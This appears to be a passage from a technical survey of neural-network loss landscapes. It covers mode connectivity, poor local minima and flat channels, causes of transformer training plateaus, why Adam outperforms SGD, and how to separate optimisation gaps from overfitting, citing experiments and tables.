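On the two-weight surface, a single bend is enough to keep the loss low between two global minima, (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). The loss is 0.158 halfway along the straight line between them. The curve with ψ = (0.75, 0.75) bends towards the line of minima, and the loss along it stays below 0.0002.

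Draxler and colleagues suggest that spare capacity makes the paths possible. Suppose two networks differ only in the order of two hidden units. Swapping the units gradually may raise the loss partway through if no other units are available. A spare unit can first copy one of the two and take over its outgoing weight. The original then has no effect on the output, so its incoming weights can change freely until it matches the other unit. Repeating such moves completes the swap without raising the loss. In the experiments, barriers also shrank as networks became wider and deeper.

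The paths show that the trained networks do not sit at the bottom of separate, steep-sided valleys, at least for the designs tested. But ten equally poor solutions could also be connected, so the paths do not show that the networks were close to the lowest possible loss. The best image networks were close to it, because their losses were nearly zero and cross-entropy cannot be negative. The DenseNet with a loss of 0.0005, for example, has an optimisation gap of at most 0.0005. For the small convolutional network with a loss of 0.543, the same reasoning only limits the gap to 0.543, so that network could still be far from the lowest possible loss.

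There is less evidence for recurrent networks. Draxler and colleagues report that in 2016 Daniel Freeman and Joan Bruna found paths without large loss barriers between recurrent networks trained to predict the next word, but found a more rugged loss surface for plain convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

Later studies found that even straight paths can have low loss once the hidden units of one network are reordered to match the other's. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) studied copies of a network that share early training and then continue separately. If they split late enough, a network with their averaged weights performs better than the copies. The copies also spread out in many directions, with no sign of a limit for about 300 copies of a small image network. Yunis concludes that mode connectivity is more complex and more general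 than earlier work suggested, and that the common theoretical explanations for it fail.

### Starting weights that lead to bad solutions

Goldblum and colleagues looked for poor minima by changing where training starts. They trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, which reached a loss of 1.57. Then they built a deep fully connected ReLU network that computed the same function, with biases large enough to keep every unit active on every image. They proved that such a network has a local minimum wherever the linear classifier does. This result extends the earlier constructions to deep networks with several outputs. They also tried random starting weights with unusually large biases.

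| Starting weights | Loss at the start | Loss after training | Length of the gradient after training | Smallest Hessian eigenvalue after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.60 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| Copy of the linear classifier | 1.570 | 1.570 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| Biases raised by 20 | 31.2 | 2.33 | 0.009 | 0.0005 |
| Biases random between −50 and 50 | 51.4 | 2.32 | 0.005 | 0.0000 |
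| Biases random between −10 and 10, no momentum | 12.2 | 0.22 | 0.056 | 0.0013 |

Giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10% results in a loss of 2.30, so two of these networks ended slightly worse than guessing. The default start led to a far better solution with the same kind of network and data, so the optimisation gaps are certainly large. It is less certain that the end points are local minima. Their gradients are small but not zero, and the run that stayed at the linear solution ended with a larger gradient than the successful run. The eigenvalues are also numerical estimates, so some of these runs may have stopped in flat regions instead.

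The solution copied from the linear classifier was extremely sharp, with a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 114,000, compared with 24 for the solution reached from the default start. By the stability rule for plain gradient descent, a run could settle at the copied solution only with a step size below about 0.00002, while 0.08 would be small enough at the default one. This may help explain why ordinary training seldom ends at such sharp points. Goldblum and colleagues themselves conclude that poor minima are easy to find with bad settings, and that people have refined starting weights and optimisers over the years until training avoids them.

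Training from ordinary starting weights can also fail if the target is hard enough. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) describes a small network whose weights were set by hand to fit a rapidly oscillating function. Training a network of the same design essentially never found a solution as good, because randomly started networks tend to compute smooth functions and to keep doing so as they learn. Since the hand-set weights were a better solution, this was also an optimisation failure, though not necessarily one caused by a local minimum.

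### Counting the traps in a small network

Safran and Shamir's teacher-student problem remains the clearest case in which ordinary random starts lead to poor minima. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) analyses the same problem without searching through all the weights. With normally distributed inputs, the expected loss depends only on the dot products between the units' weight vectors. The paper derives equations for how these dot products change during training. The equations depend only on the number of hidden units, not on the number of inputs.

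Local minima are the attractive fixed points of these equations, meaning values that stay the same during training and that nearby runs approach. They fall into families based on how many student units point away from the teacher's units. The other student units adjust to cancel the resulting error, and this adjustment holds the misdirected units in place. Each family has its own loss, so trapped runs end at one of a few distinct loss values.

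Huang and colleagues followed 10,000 random starts for a teacher with 17 units:

| Student units pointing the wrong way | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | none | none |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | none |

Extra width removes some poor minima and makes others harder to reach. Adding one unit makes the family of minima with a single misdirected unit unstable. When the researchers added an inactive unit at one of the poor minima and disturbed the weights slightly, training moved away from it, whereas without the extra unit training returned to it. Families with two or more misdirected units can survive in the wider network, in forms that have no counterpart in the narrower one.

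The size of the benefit is not entirely clear. In a separate comparison of optimisers in the same paper, plain gradient descent had a success rate of only 77.5% with 19 student units, but 99.5% when the outgoing weights could also change. Safran and Shamir saw no failures with two extra units, which agrees better with the higher figures.

The results also apply to SGD if every step uses a new example and the step size shrinks as the number of inputs grows. In that limit the noise averages out, so SGD gets stuck in the same places. The analysis covers only networks with one hidden layer.

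### Can noise free a trapped run?

With a fixed step size, mini-batch noise can eventually carry a run out of a local minimum. Azizian and colleagues calculated how long SGD takes to reach a global minimum on a general smooth surface. In their introductory example, with equally strong noise in all directions, the expected number of steps is roughly

exp(2h/(ησ²))

where σ² is the variance of the noise in each direction. The height h is the largest climb that the run may have to make on the way. This can include a climb out of a trap that does not lie between the start and the global minimum, because noise can push the run into it.

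Because the step size is in the exponent, halving it squares the waiting time. If the formula gives 22,000 steps at one step size, it gives about 485 million at half that size. Lowering the learning rate can therefore keep a run in a minimum that it would otherwise have escaped through noise.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports escapes of this kind in real training runs. The networks were stuck in a state of rank one, behind a barrier in the loss. With the batch size fixed at 64, the logarithm of the escape time rose almost exactly in proportion to the inverse of the learning rate. The loss rose by only about 0.003 along the lowest route over the barrier, but the escape times implied a far higher barrier, so the noise did not carry the networks out by the easiest route. The experiment shows that a local minimum can cause a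 long plateau, and that the plateau can end without any change to the training settings.

### Flat channels that look like minima

In some training runs that seem to have reached a local minimum, the loss is still slowly falling. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, traced this to pairs of hidden units. The incoming weights of the two units become increasingly similar, while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The units' large contributions nearly cancel, and the small difference that remains helps the network fit the data.

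For a single input x, such a pair computes

A[φ((u + ε)x) − φ((u − ε)x)]

where φ is a smooth non-linear function. If ε shrinks and A grows so that 2Aε stays equal to some constant c, the result approaches cxφ′(ux). Together, the two units then multiply the input by a gate, φ′(ux), which neither can do alone. The network gets closer to this function the further the weights diverge, so the lowest loss in the channel lies at infinity.

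Progress along a channel soon becomes very slow. As A grows, the remaining possible reduction in loss shrinks in proportion to 1/A², and the slope in proportion to 1/A³. With infinitely small steps, doubling A takes roughly 16 times as long as it took to reach its current value. The sharpness grows like A², so gradient descent with a fixed step size reaches the edge of stability and stalls. A penalty on large weights also stops progress along the channel at a finite point.

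Martinelli and colleagues found that training from standard random weights entered these channels with substantial probability on all their test problems. Rougher target functions led to more channels. The tests used artificial regression data and small fully connected networks, some with several hidden layers. Losses in the channels were about the same as at ordinary minima, and in one small example the best solution lay at the end of a channel. A run that stalls in a channel has therefore not necessarily reached a poor solution. Martinelli and colleagues expect large models to have channels too, but had not yet measured how common they are there.

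### What would settle the matter for large networks

Proving that a large network has stopped at a poor local minimum requires evidence both that the end point is a local minimum and that the same network can reach a much lower loss on the same data.

It is hard to certify that a transformer has reached a local minimum. Safran and Shamir's test requires every eigenvalue of the Hessian to be positive. Even a true minimum of a transformer would fail this test, because the symmetries of attention leave the loss constant along thousands of directions per head. A certificate for transformers would have to exclude those directions, then distinguish the remaining nearly flat ones from channels in which the loss is still falling.

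It is easier to look for a better solution. If another run with the same network and data reaches a lower training loss, the first run's optimisation gap was at least the difference between the two losses. Failing to find a better solution proves little when the lowest possible loss is unknown, as it is for language models, which cannot predict every next word with certainty. Finding one does not show whether the first run was trapped or merely slow. Continuing the first run with full gradients and small steps can help distinguish the two, because if the loss keeps falling steadily, the run had not reached a minimum.

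## What slows the training of transformers?

Transformers often train for long stretches while the loss barely falls. Saddles, uneven curvature, gradient noise and an excessive step size can each cause these plateaus. The best evidence that saddles cause them comes from small transformers trained on artificial tasks. In language models, most of the evidence points to curvature and noise.

### A small transformer that learns where to look

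In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to add neighbouring numbers. The network reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16. It must output the first number unchanged, then the sum of each later number and the one before it, modulo 17. If the input starts 5, 14, 9, the correct output starts 5, 2, 6. They used Adam with a constant learning rate and 256 new sequences at every step, so the network could not memorise its training data.

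The network soon learned to copy the first number, but then the loss stalled. During the plateau, the network tended to repeat the same output, and its internal representations of different positions became nearly parallel. Then the loss dropped suddenly and the network solved the task.

Attention changed more gradually than the loss. To get an output right, the network has to attend to the one or two inputs that determine it. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention on these inputs. It rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the whole run, and was already rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly moved.

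They then intervened to find out which part of the network was holding up training:

| Intervention | Effect on the plateau |
|---|---|
| Multiply attention to the correct inputs by 10 from the start | Shorter |
| Multiply it by 0.2 or 0.5 from the start | Much longer |
| Supply trained attention weights and embeddings | No significant plateau |
| Supply a trained feed-forward network (MLP) | Plateau remains |
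| Supply trained embeddings and a trained output layer | Plateau remains |

Slow learning of attention therefore causes much of the delay in this task. This doesn't establish that a saddle makes attention slow, but hidden progress would be expected near one. On the two-weight surface from earlier, both weights can grow tenfold, from (0.01, 0.01) to (0.1, 0.1), while the loss falls by only 2%. Attention scores also depend on a product of query and key weights, so the loss can have a saddle where both are zero. A saddle there would explain why trained attention weights helped and a trained feed-forward network did not.

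But the interventions would probably have similar effects without a saddle. Strengthening the correct attention makes the loss more sensitive to the weights that produce it, which also speeds up learning along a shallow direction in a bowl. Identifying a saddle requires measuring the gradient and the Hessian during the plateau. Gopalani and Hu note that saddle-to-saddle theories of transformers assume diagonal attention and starting weights close to zero, and they leave open why attention is slow to learn.

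*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports Hessian measurements from a plateau in a different task. At one representative point, the largest eigenvalue was about 2.8 and the smallest about −0.005. The smallest eigenvalue became positive after training converged. With a step size of 1/2.8, plain gradient descent would need about 1,300 steps to increase its displacement along the direction of negative curvature tenfold. If a saddle was nearby, uneven curvature was a large part of why leaving it took so long. But as with Sankar and Balasubramanian's networks, negative curvature alone does not prove that there was one.

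The link to saddles is clearer in a simplified kind of attention studied in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024). Its attention weights don't depend on the input, and the network squares the signals between layers. The researchers generated sequences in which tokens interact in groups of four. When they trained a three-layer network, its loss paused at the lowest value possible with interactions between pairs, then again at the lowest value possible with groups of three. The layers started to change in order from last to first.

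In a two-layer version, the gradient of the first layer's weights contains those same weights as a factor. Such a factor also produces the saddle at zero weights in other networks. A more standard transformer trained on Wikipedia text also learned simple interactions before complex ones. However, a network can learn things in order without pausing between them, so this result is weaker evidence that saddles delay language models.

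### Early plateaus from steps that are too large

Language models get most of their training during pre-training, when they learn to predict the next token in large text collections. Pre-training usually starts with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually to its peak. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the warm-up is too short by training models with 93 million and 170 million parameters and tracking the sharpness of the loss.

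Sharpness was very low at the random starting weights, shot up after the first update and then fell steeply. When the warm-up lasted only 16 steps, the loss spiked and reached a plateau around the end of the warm-up. This happened in both models at all five peak learning rates, and higher rates produced higher spikes.

The stability limit explains how a step can be large and yet achieve little. Suppose that no curvature along a step of plain gradient descent exceeds Λ or is negative. The step then lowers the loss by at least

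η(1 − ηΛ/2)‖∇L‖²

The factor in brackets reaches zero at η = 2/Λ, so a step of that size guarantees no improvement, however large the gradient is. With a larger step, the loss can rise. Zhou and colleagues prove a version of this result for methods that rescale the gradient, as Adam does, though they treat the rescaling as fixed.

A plateau of this kind comes from instability. In these runs, the steps were too long for the steepest directions, and a larger learning rate made the spikes worse. Keeping the learning rate low for longer prevents the instability. Near a saddle, by contrast, the steps are short because the gradient is small, so a moderately larger learning rate speeds up the escape, and keeping the rate low would prolong the delay.

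Accordingly, the warm-up that gave the lowest loss grew in proportion to the peak learning rate as that rate rose from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁻⁸. Doubling the rate again, to 2⁻⁷, left the best warm-up at 1,024 steps, so this proportionality holds only within a range. The sharpness measurements use the ordinary Hessian, but Adam's stability limit depends on the curvature after rescaling, which may have fallen at a different rate.

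*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026), which covers models with up to 7 billion parameters, reports the opposite trend, with sharpness rising before training reaches the edge of stability. The two findings may be compatible. If sharpness tends to move towards 2/η, it would fall in runs that start above this limit and rise in runs that start below it.

### A river valley under the loss curve

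After the warm-up, noise can hide steady progress, as in the warmup-stable-decay schedules from the section on curvature and noise. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, compare the loss surface to a river valley, where steep walls enclose a floor that slopes gently downwards. A simple surface of this kind is

L(x, y) = 50x² − 0.1y

Here x is the distance from the middle of the valley and y is the distance along it. The surface is convex and has no critical point, because its slope along the floor is 0.1 everywhere. With learning rate η, each step takes the run to a point where the floor is 0.01η lower.

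Suppose that mini-batch noise adds a variance of 40 to the gradient across the valley and none along it. Three runs that start at (0, 0) compare as follows after 1,000 steps:

| Learning rate | Loss at the floor | Average height above the floor | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 throughout | −0.010 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 throughout | −0.100 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 for 900 steps, then 0.001 | −0.091 | 0.011 | −0.080 |

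The larger learning rate moves the run along the valley ten times as fast, but noise keeps it high on the walls. In the third run, the average loss is 0.11 just before the learning rate drops and about −0.08 30 steps later. The valley floor descends by only 0.0003 in those steps, so nearly all of the sudden improvement reflects progress the run had already made.

To look for such a valley in a real model, Wen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They saved its weights after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then measured the loss along the straight line between the two points. The loss was lower in the middle than at either end, as expected if noise had left the weights on different parts of the valley's walls. When they instead lowered the learning rate between 20 and 25 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly along the line.

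An experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports the idea that noise hides progress. After 10 billion tokens, they divided the learning rate by 16, multiplied the batch size by 16, or did both with a factor of 4. The three loss curves were nearly identical, but dividing the learning rate alone by 4 gave a different curve. If the loss had been high because of swings that occur even with exact gradients, a larger batch should have done little to lower it. If a saddle had been holding up training, a lower learning rate should have slowed the escape.

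Wen and colleagues suggest that the valley comes from differences in how predictable words are. They illustrate this with a model that predicts a person's name from the city where the person lives. At the best prediction for one city, the sum of the curvatures is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of the names. If 99% of residents have one name and 1% another, the sum is about 0.02, but if ten names are equally common, it is 0.9. Predictable names therefore produce the gently curved floor, and uncertain ones produce the steep walls. In their simulations, the model learned the predictable names while the learning rate was high and improved on the uncertain ones as it fell.

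The river-valley theory allows slight negative curvature along the floor, so finding some in a language model would not refute it. But the theory assumes the slope is never zero in the region training crosses, which rules out a saddle there. Its analysis of SGD also assumes a straight valley with no noise along the floor. The theory therefore explains how a valley can hide progress, but it does not show that every flat stretch in pre-training is a valley.

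### Two explanations for Adam's advantage

SGD with momentum trains many image networks about as well as Adam, but it usually does worse on transformers. In *Why Transformers Need Adam*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the Hessian to find out why. The eigenvalues of the full Hessian had similar distributions in transformers and convolutional networks, so the overall spread of curvature could not explain the difference.

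They then divided the Hessian into blocks, one for each group of weights, such as the queries of one layer or the embeddings. The blocks had similar eigenvalue distributions in convolutional networks but very different ones in transformers. The average distance between the distributions, on the paper's scale, was about 0.1 for two convolutional networks, 53 for the language model BERT and 83 for GPT-2. The larger this distance was, the further SGD fell behind. SGD also fell behind on an image network without attention whose blocks had very different distributions.

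How much separate learning rates help depends on how the curvatures are arranged across blocks of weights. Suppose a bowl-shaped loss has four weights in two blocks, one with curvatures 1 and 2 and the other with 1,000 and 2,000. With a single learning rate, the condition number is 2,000, but a separate rate for each block reduces it to 2. If one block instead has curvatures 1 and 1,000 and the other has 2 and 2,000, separate rates reduce it only to 1,000. Adam's rate for each weight can also help within a block, but only if the steep and shallow directions involve different weights.

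*In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) compared Adam and SGD on two nine-weight bowls with the same eigenvalues. Adam clearly beat SGD on the bowl whose blocks differed in curvature. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) calculates that Adam could be five times as fast as gradient descent on bowls of this kind. According to *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025), the gradients also differ in size between blocks. These differences have less effect on methods like Adam, which depend mostly on the gradient's sign.

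A second explanation is that some tokens are much rarer than others in text. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, sorted tokens by frequency and tracked the loss on each group while training GPT-2. Adam improved on every group, while SGD made little or no progress on the rare tokens. This slowed SGD overall because rare tokens together make up a large part of any text.

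To see why SGD learns rare tokens slowly, suppose that each token has its own weight and a quadratic loss with curvature 1. In the average loss, a token that makes up a share π of the data contributes a quadratic with curvature π. Each step of gradient descent with step size η then multiplies the weight's distance from its optimum by 1 − ηπ. If the most common token has a share of 0.1, a step size of 10 brings its weight to the optimum in one step. With the same step size, the weight of a token with a share of 0.0001 needs about 2,300 steps to get ten times closer to its optimum. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, moves both weights by the same amount at each step.

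Kunstner and colleagues also found the gap between Adam and gradient descent on images. They added about 10,000 rare classes to MNIST, with five images each, which together made up half of the data. Adam made progress on that half, but gradient descent made almost none. They found the same gap in a linear model with cross-entropy loss, even with full gradients. That loss is convex, so it has no saddles or poor local minima, and full gradients have no mini-batch noise. Adam's advantage therefore doesn't require any of the three. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) analyses a minimal model of the same imbalance, in which the softmax still makes the weights for different tokens depend on one another.

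The two explanations overlap, since rare tokens are one reason curvature can differ between groups of weights. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) points out that they conflict over vision transformers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that Adam did much better on these models, while Kunstner and colleagues found little difference when the image classes were balanced.

### Testing the explanations one at a time

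Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, varied the data and the architecture separately. They tuned the learning rate and momentum for each optimiser and compared the final training losses:

| Experiment | Final loss of SGD compared with Adam |
|---|---|
| GPT-style transformer on web text | About 8% higher |
| Same text, with gated convolutions in place of attention | About 10% higher |
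| Transformer on DNA with a nearly uniform five-token vocabulary | About 11% higher |
| Modern vision transformer on images with many rare classes | About 3% higher |
| Vision transformer on ImageNet-21K | About 12% lower |

Adam can have a clear advantage without attention or rare tokens, and rare classes do not guarantee a large one. The last experiment shows that a transformer's mixture of components is not enough by itself to make Adam better. It is weaker evidence against the curvature explanation, because one cannot infer from the mixture how much the curvature of the blocks differed during that run.

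They also trained the text model with Adam for some layers and SGD for the rest. Using Adam only for the output layer closed 69% of the gap, and using it only for the embeddings closed 33%. Using it for both of these and the normalisation layers closed 88%. The output layer and the embeddings contain separate weights for each token, so rare tokens probably do contribute to the gap on ordinary text.

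In every setting tested, larger batches shifted the advantage from SGD towards Adam when the number of training examples was fixed, but the batch size at which Adam took the lead varied. On DNA, Adam led at every batch size, while SGD was still ahead for one image network at a batch size of 65,536. Larger batches reduce noise but leave fewer steps, so differences in progress per step matter more. The comparison does not fully separate these two effects.

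One of their experiments suggests that SGD is slow on transformers but does not get trapped. They trained a model for 80 passes over a small collection of stories, switching from Adam to SGD at various points. SGD took longer than Adam but also brought the training loss close to zero. When they instead trained the model for a single pass over a large collection of web text, SGD did not catch up with Adam.

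Adam's success does not rule out saddles as a cause of slow training, because Adam can also shorten a delay at a saddle. In the three-weight network from earlier, gradient descent starting from 0.01 with a step size of 0.1 needs about 1,000 steps to get away from the saddle. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, the same property that helps with rare tokens, so with a learning rate of 0.01 it needs about 100 steps or fewer.

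### How much a full curvature correction saves

Adam's separate learning rates are only a rough correction for uneven curvature. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, estimated how much a far more complete correction could save. They used the Gauss-Newton method, which takes the step

Δw = −G⁻¹∇L

The matrix G is the part of the Hessian that comes from the convex error measure. It leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs, so it has no negative curvature.

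They trained language models with 150 million parameters, starting each run from weights that Adam had already trained briefly. For comparison, they used Muon and SOAP, two newer optimisers that approximate curvature within each layer. With extremely large batches, the number of steps needed to reach a loss of 3.25 on held-out text was:

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | 54 |
| Gauss-Newton, separately for each layer | 78 |
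| SOAP | 292 |

Muon needed about 16 times as many steps as Gauss-Newton, so correcting for curvature can save a large share of the steps. Most of the benefit remains when Gauss-Newton ignores how layers interact.

However, the savings depend on batch size. With batches of up to 4 million tokens, Gauss-Newton and SOAP performed about equally well. Better curvature information helps little when noise in the gradient limits progress, so this result is consistent with the view that curvature and noise both slow training.

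Fewer steps do not mean less training time. Abreu and colleagues computed each Gauss-Newton step by running many steps of Muon on a simplified version of the loss. At a batch size of 240 million tokens, each Gauss-Newton step contains about 1,800 inner steps, so 54 of them contain nearly 100,000. Their implementation was about 1.5 times slower than standard training. The study therefore sets a target for methods that need less computation, but does not yet offer a faster way to train.

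Saddles may still have played a part in the delay even though G has no negative curvature, because a method that ignores negative curvature can leave a saddle in one step. On the two-weight surface, for example, the smallest Gauss-Newton step from (0.01, 0.01), close to the saddle, leads to about (50, 50), which is much too far. But Abreu and colleagues search along each step for the best length, and such a search would stop at the global minimum (1, 1). Their comparison also starts after a short period of Adam training, so it provides no evidence about plateaus at the very beginning.

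### What would settle the question

Measurements of negative curvature during real training runs would help most in determining what slows the training of transformers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that most negative eigenvalues disappeared during training in the transformers they examined. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports that negative curvature persists throughout language-model pre-training but is small compared with the largest positive curvature.

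The size of the eigenvalues is not enough to show whether saddles slow training, because weak negative curvature can still accompany a long delay, as in the earlier saddle examples. We also need to know how large the gradient is on a plateau and how much of the later fall in loss comes from movement along directions of negative curvature.

Changing one thing at a time during a plateau could then separate the causes. Each cause predicts a different pattern of responses:

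| Change during the plateau | Delay at a saddle | Noise in a valley | Unstable steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the learning rate | Plateau lasts longer | Loss drops quickly, then falls more slowly | Loss starts to fall again |
| Enlarge the batch, same learning rate | Little change, or a longer delay if noise was helping | Loss drops quickly | Little change |
| Move the weights slightly along the most negative curvature | Plateau ends sooner | No lasting effect | No lasting effect |

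For the last test, a random move of the same length would serve as a control. Every run should start from the same saved weights and optimiser state, since resetting Adam's running averages would itself change the steps. Finding the direction of most negative curvature takes repeated Hessian-vector products. This is practical for models with around 100 million parameters, and Zhou and colleagues have already tracked the largest eigenvalues at that size.

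## How to tell an optimisation failure from overfitting

A high test loss can occur because training stopped at a high training loss, or even though the network fits its training data almost perfectly. A better optimiser would help only in the first case.

### Splitting the test loss into three parts

The test loss is the sum of the lowest reachable training loss, the optimisation gap and the generalisation gap. We can measure only the generalisation gap directly. The other two add up to the training loss, but we usually can't tell how much each contributes because we don't know the lowest training loss the network could reach.

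Any weights with a lower training loss give a lower bound on the optimisation gap. If a run ends at a training loss of 0.80 and other weights for the same network give 0.30 on the same data, the gap is at least 0.50. *Training Under Challenge* (Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) bases a monitoring method on this inequality. The method constructs alternative weights, for instance by refitting part of the network, and checks whether any have a lower loss. If none do, better weights may still exist among those it did not try.

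An upper bound on the optimisation gap is harder to find. If the loss cannot be negative, the gap is at most the training loss. Restarting training many times gives a rough idea of the gap but no guarantee, because all the runs may end at the same poor minimum, as *Bounding Global and Local Compression Error of Signal Parameterizations* (2026) points out.

Suppose that four networks train on the same data and that, unlike in practice, we know the lowest training loss each could reach:

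| Network | Lowest reachable training loss | Training loss | Test loss | Optimisation gap | Generalisation gap | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.88 | Overfitting |
| B | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.05 | Failed optimisation |
| C | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Too little capacity |
| D | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Both gaps at once |

B and C have the same training and test losses, so their loss curves could look identical, but B needs better training and C needs to be larger. For D, closing the optimisation gap may not lower the test loss by 0.40, because the generalisation gap can grow as a network fits its training data more closely.

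Some papers divide the loss differently. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024) calls the whole training loss "approximation error", which removes the distinction between B and C. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses that term only for error caused by the network's limits and counts optimisation error separately.

### Deeper networks with higher training error

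He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) report the best-known case of failed optimisation in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They trained "plain" convolutional networks, which simply stack layers, on CIFAR-10. A 56-layer network had a higher test error than a 20-layer one. Its training error was also higher, so overfitting does not explain the gap.

Too little capacity cannot be the reason either. We could copy the trained 20-layer network into the 56-layer one and have the other 36 layers pass on their inputs unchanged. A layer can do this despite its ReLU because its inputs are already non-negative. The deeper network would then have the same training error as the shallower one, so the training error it actually reached was above the lowest possible by at least the gap between the two networks' results.

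He and colleagues found the same problem on ImageNet, where they also tested a remedy. They added skip connections, which add the input x of each pair of layers to its output, so that the pair computes x + F(x). If the extra layers are not needed, training only has to push F towards zero. The networks had these error rates on images kept out of training:

| Layers | Plain | With skip connections |
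|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The 34-layer plain network had a higher training error than the 18-layer one throughout the run. With skip connections, the 34-layer network had the lower error. The connections added no weights in this comparison, so extra weights cannot explain the improvement.

He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients were to blame. The networks used batch normalisation, which keeps forward signals from dying out, and the backward gradients also had healthy sizes. The 34-layer plain network still reached a competitive accuracy, so its training was working to some extent. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly. Training three times as long did not solve the problem, but that would not be expected to overcome an exponential delay. The experiment therefore shows an optimisation gap, but not whether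 the network was trapped or merely slow to converge.

*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports the same effect in simplified networks. Increasing the depth from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by 3.54 in plain networks and by 1.51 in networks with skip connections. However, the 44-layer plain network was trained at a tenth of the others' learning rate because larger rates did not work. The smaller steps may explain part of its higher loss.

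In a contrasting case, He and colleagues used skip connections to train a 1,202-layer network on CIFAR-10 to a training error below 0.1%. Its test error was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for a 110-layer network with a similar training error. They attributed the difference to overfitting, since the larger network had 19.4 million weights but only 50,000 training images.

In recurrent networks, too, differences in performance may have more to do with training than with capacity. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) found in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* that, with careful enough training, all common designs can store about five bits of task information per weight. Plain recurrent networks had slightly higher capacity but were far harder to train. So when a plain recurrent network does worse than an LSTM, the cause is more likely to be failed optimisation than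 too little capacity.

### Networks that fit random labels

Successful optimisation does not guarantee good performance on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. The images contain no information about random labels, so the networks could only memorise them. Without weight decay or other measures against overfitting, the accuracies were:

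| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Optimisation was almost perfect in all six CIFAR-10 runs, so the large differences in test accuracy come from generalisation alone. Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if these networks could fit only simple patterns, the random labels would have produced a high training error.

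Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one wide hidden layer can fit any labels on n different examples with d inputs each, using only 2n + d weights. For CIFAR-10 this is about 103,000 weights. If a network can fit its training data exactly, its lowest reachable training loss is zero, so any remaining training loss is optimisation gap. A penalty on large weights, such as weight decay, complicates this because training no longer minimises the training loss alone. AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

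### Test performance that changes after the data are fitted

A large generalisation gap does not always last. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97, with an arbitrary symbol for each number, and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen equations barely improved until about step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to become nearly perfect. They called such late improvement "grokking". The loss on the unseen equations rose from around step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell, so someone who stopped training while it was rising would have seen clear overfitting.

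The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. In another task, when the training set held 25% to 30% of the equations, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%.

Training can continue to change a network that already gets every training example right, because cross-entropy is still above zero and keeps falling. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) explain grokking, the delay between fitting the training examples and generalising to unseen ones. They describe two overlapping regions of weights, one where the loss is low on the training equations and one where it is low on unseen equations. Training first reaches weights where only the training loss is low, and may later drift into the overlap, where both losses are low.

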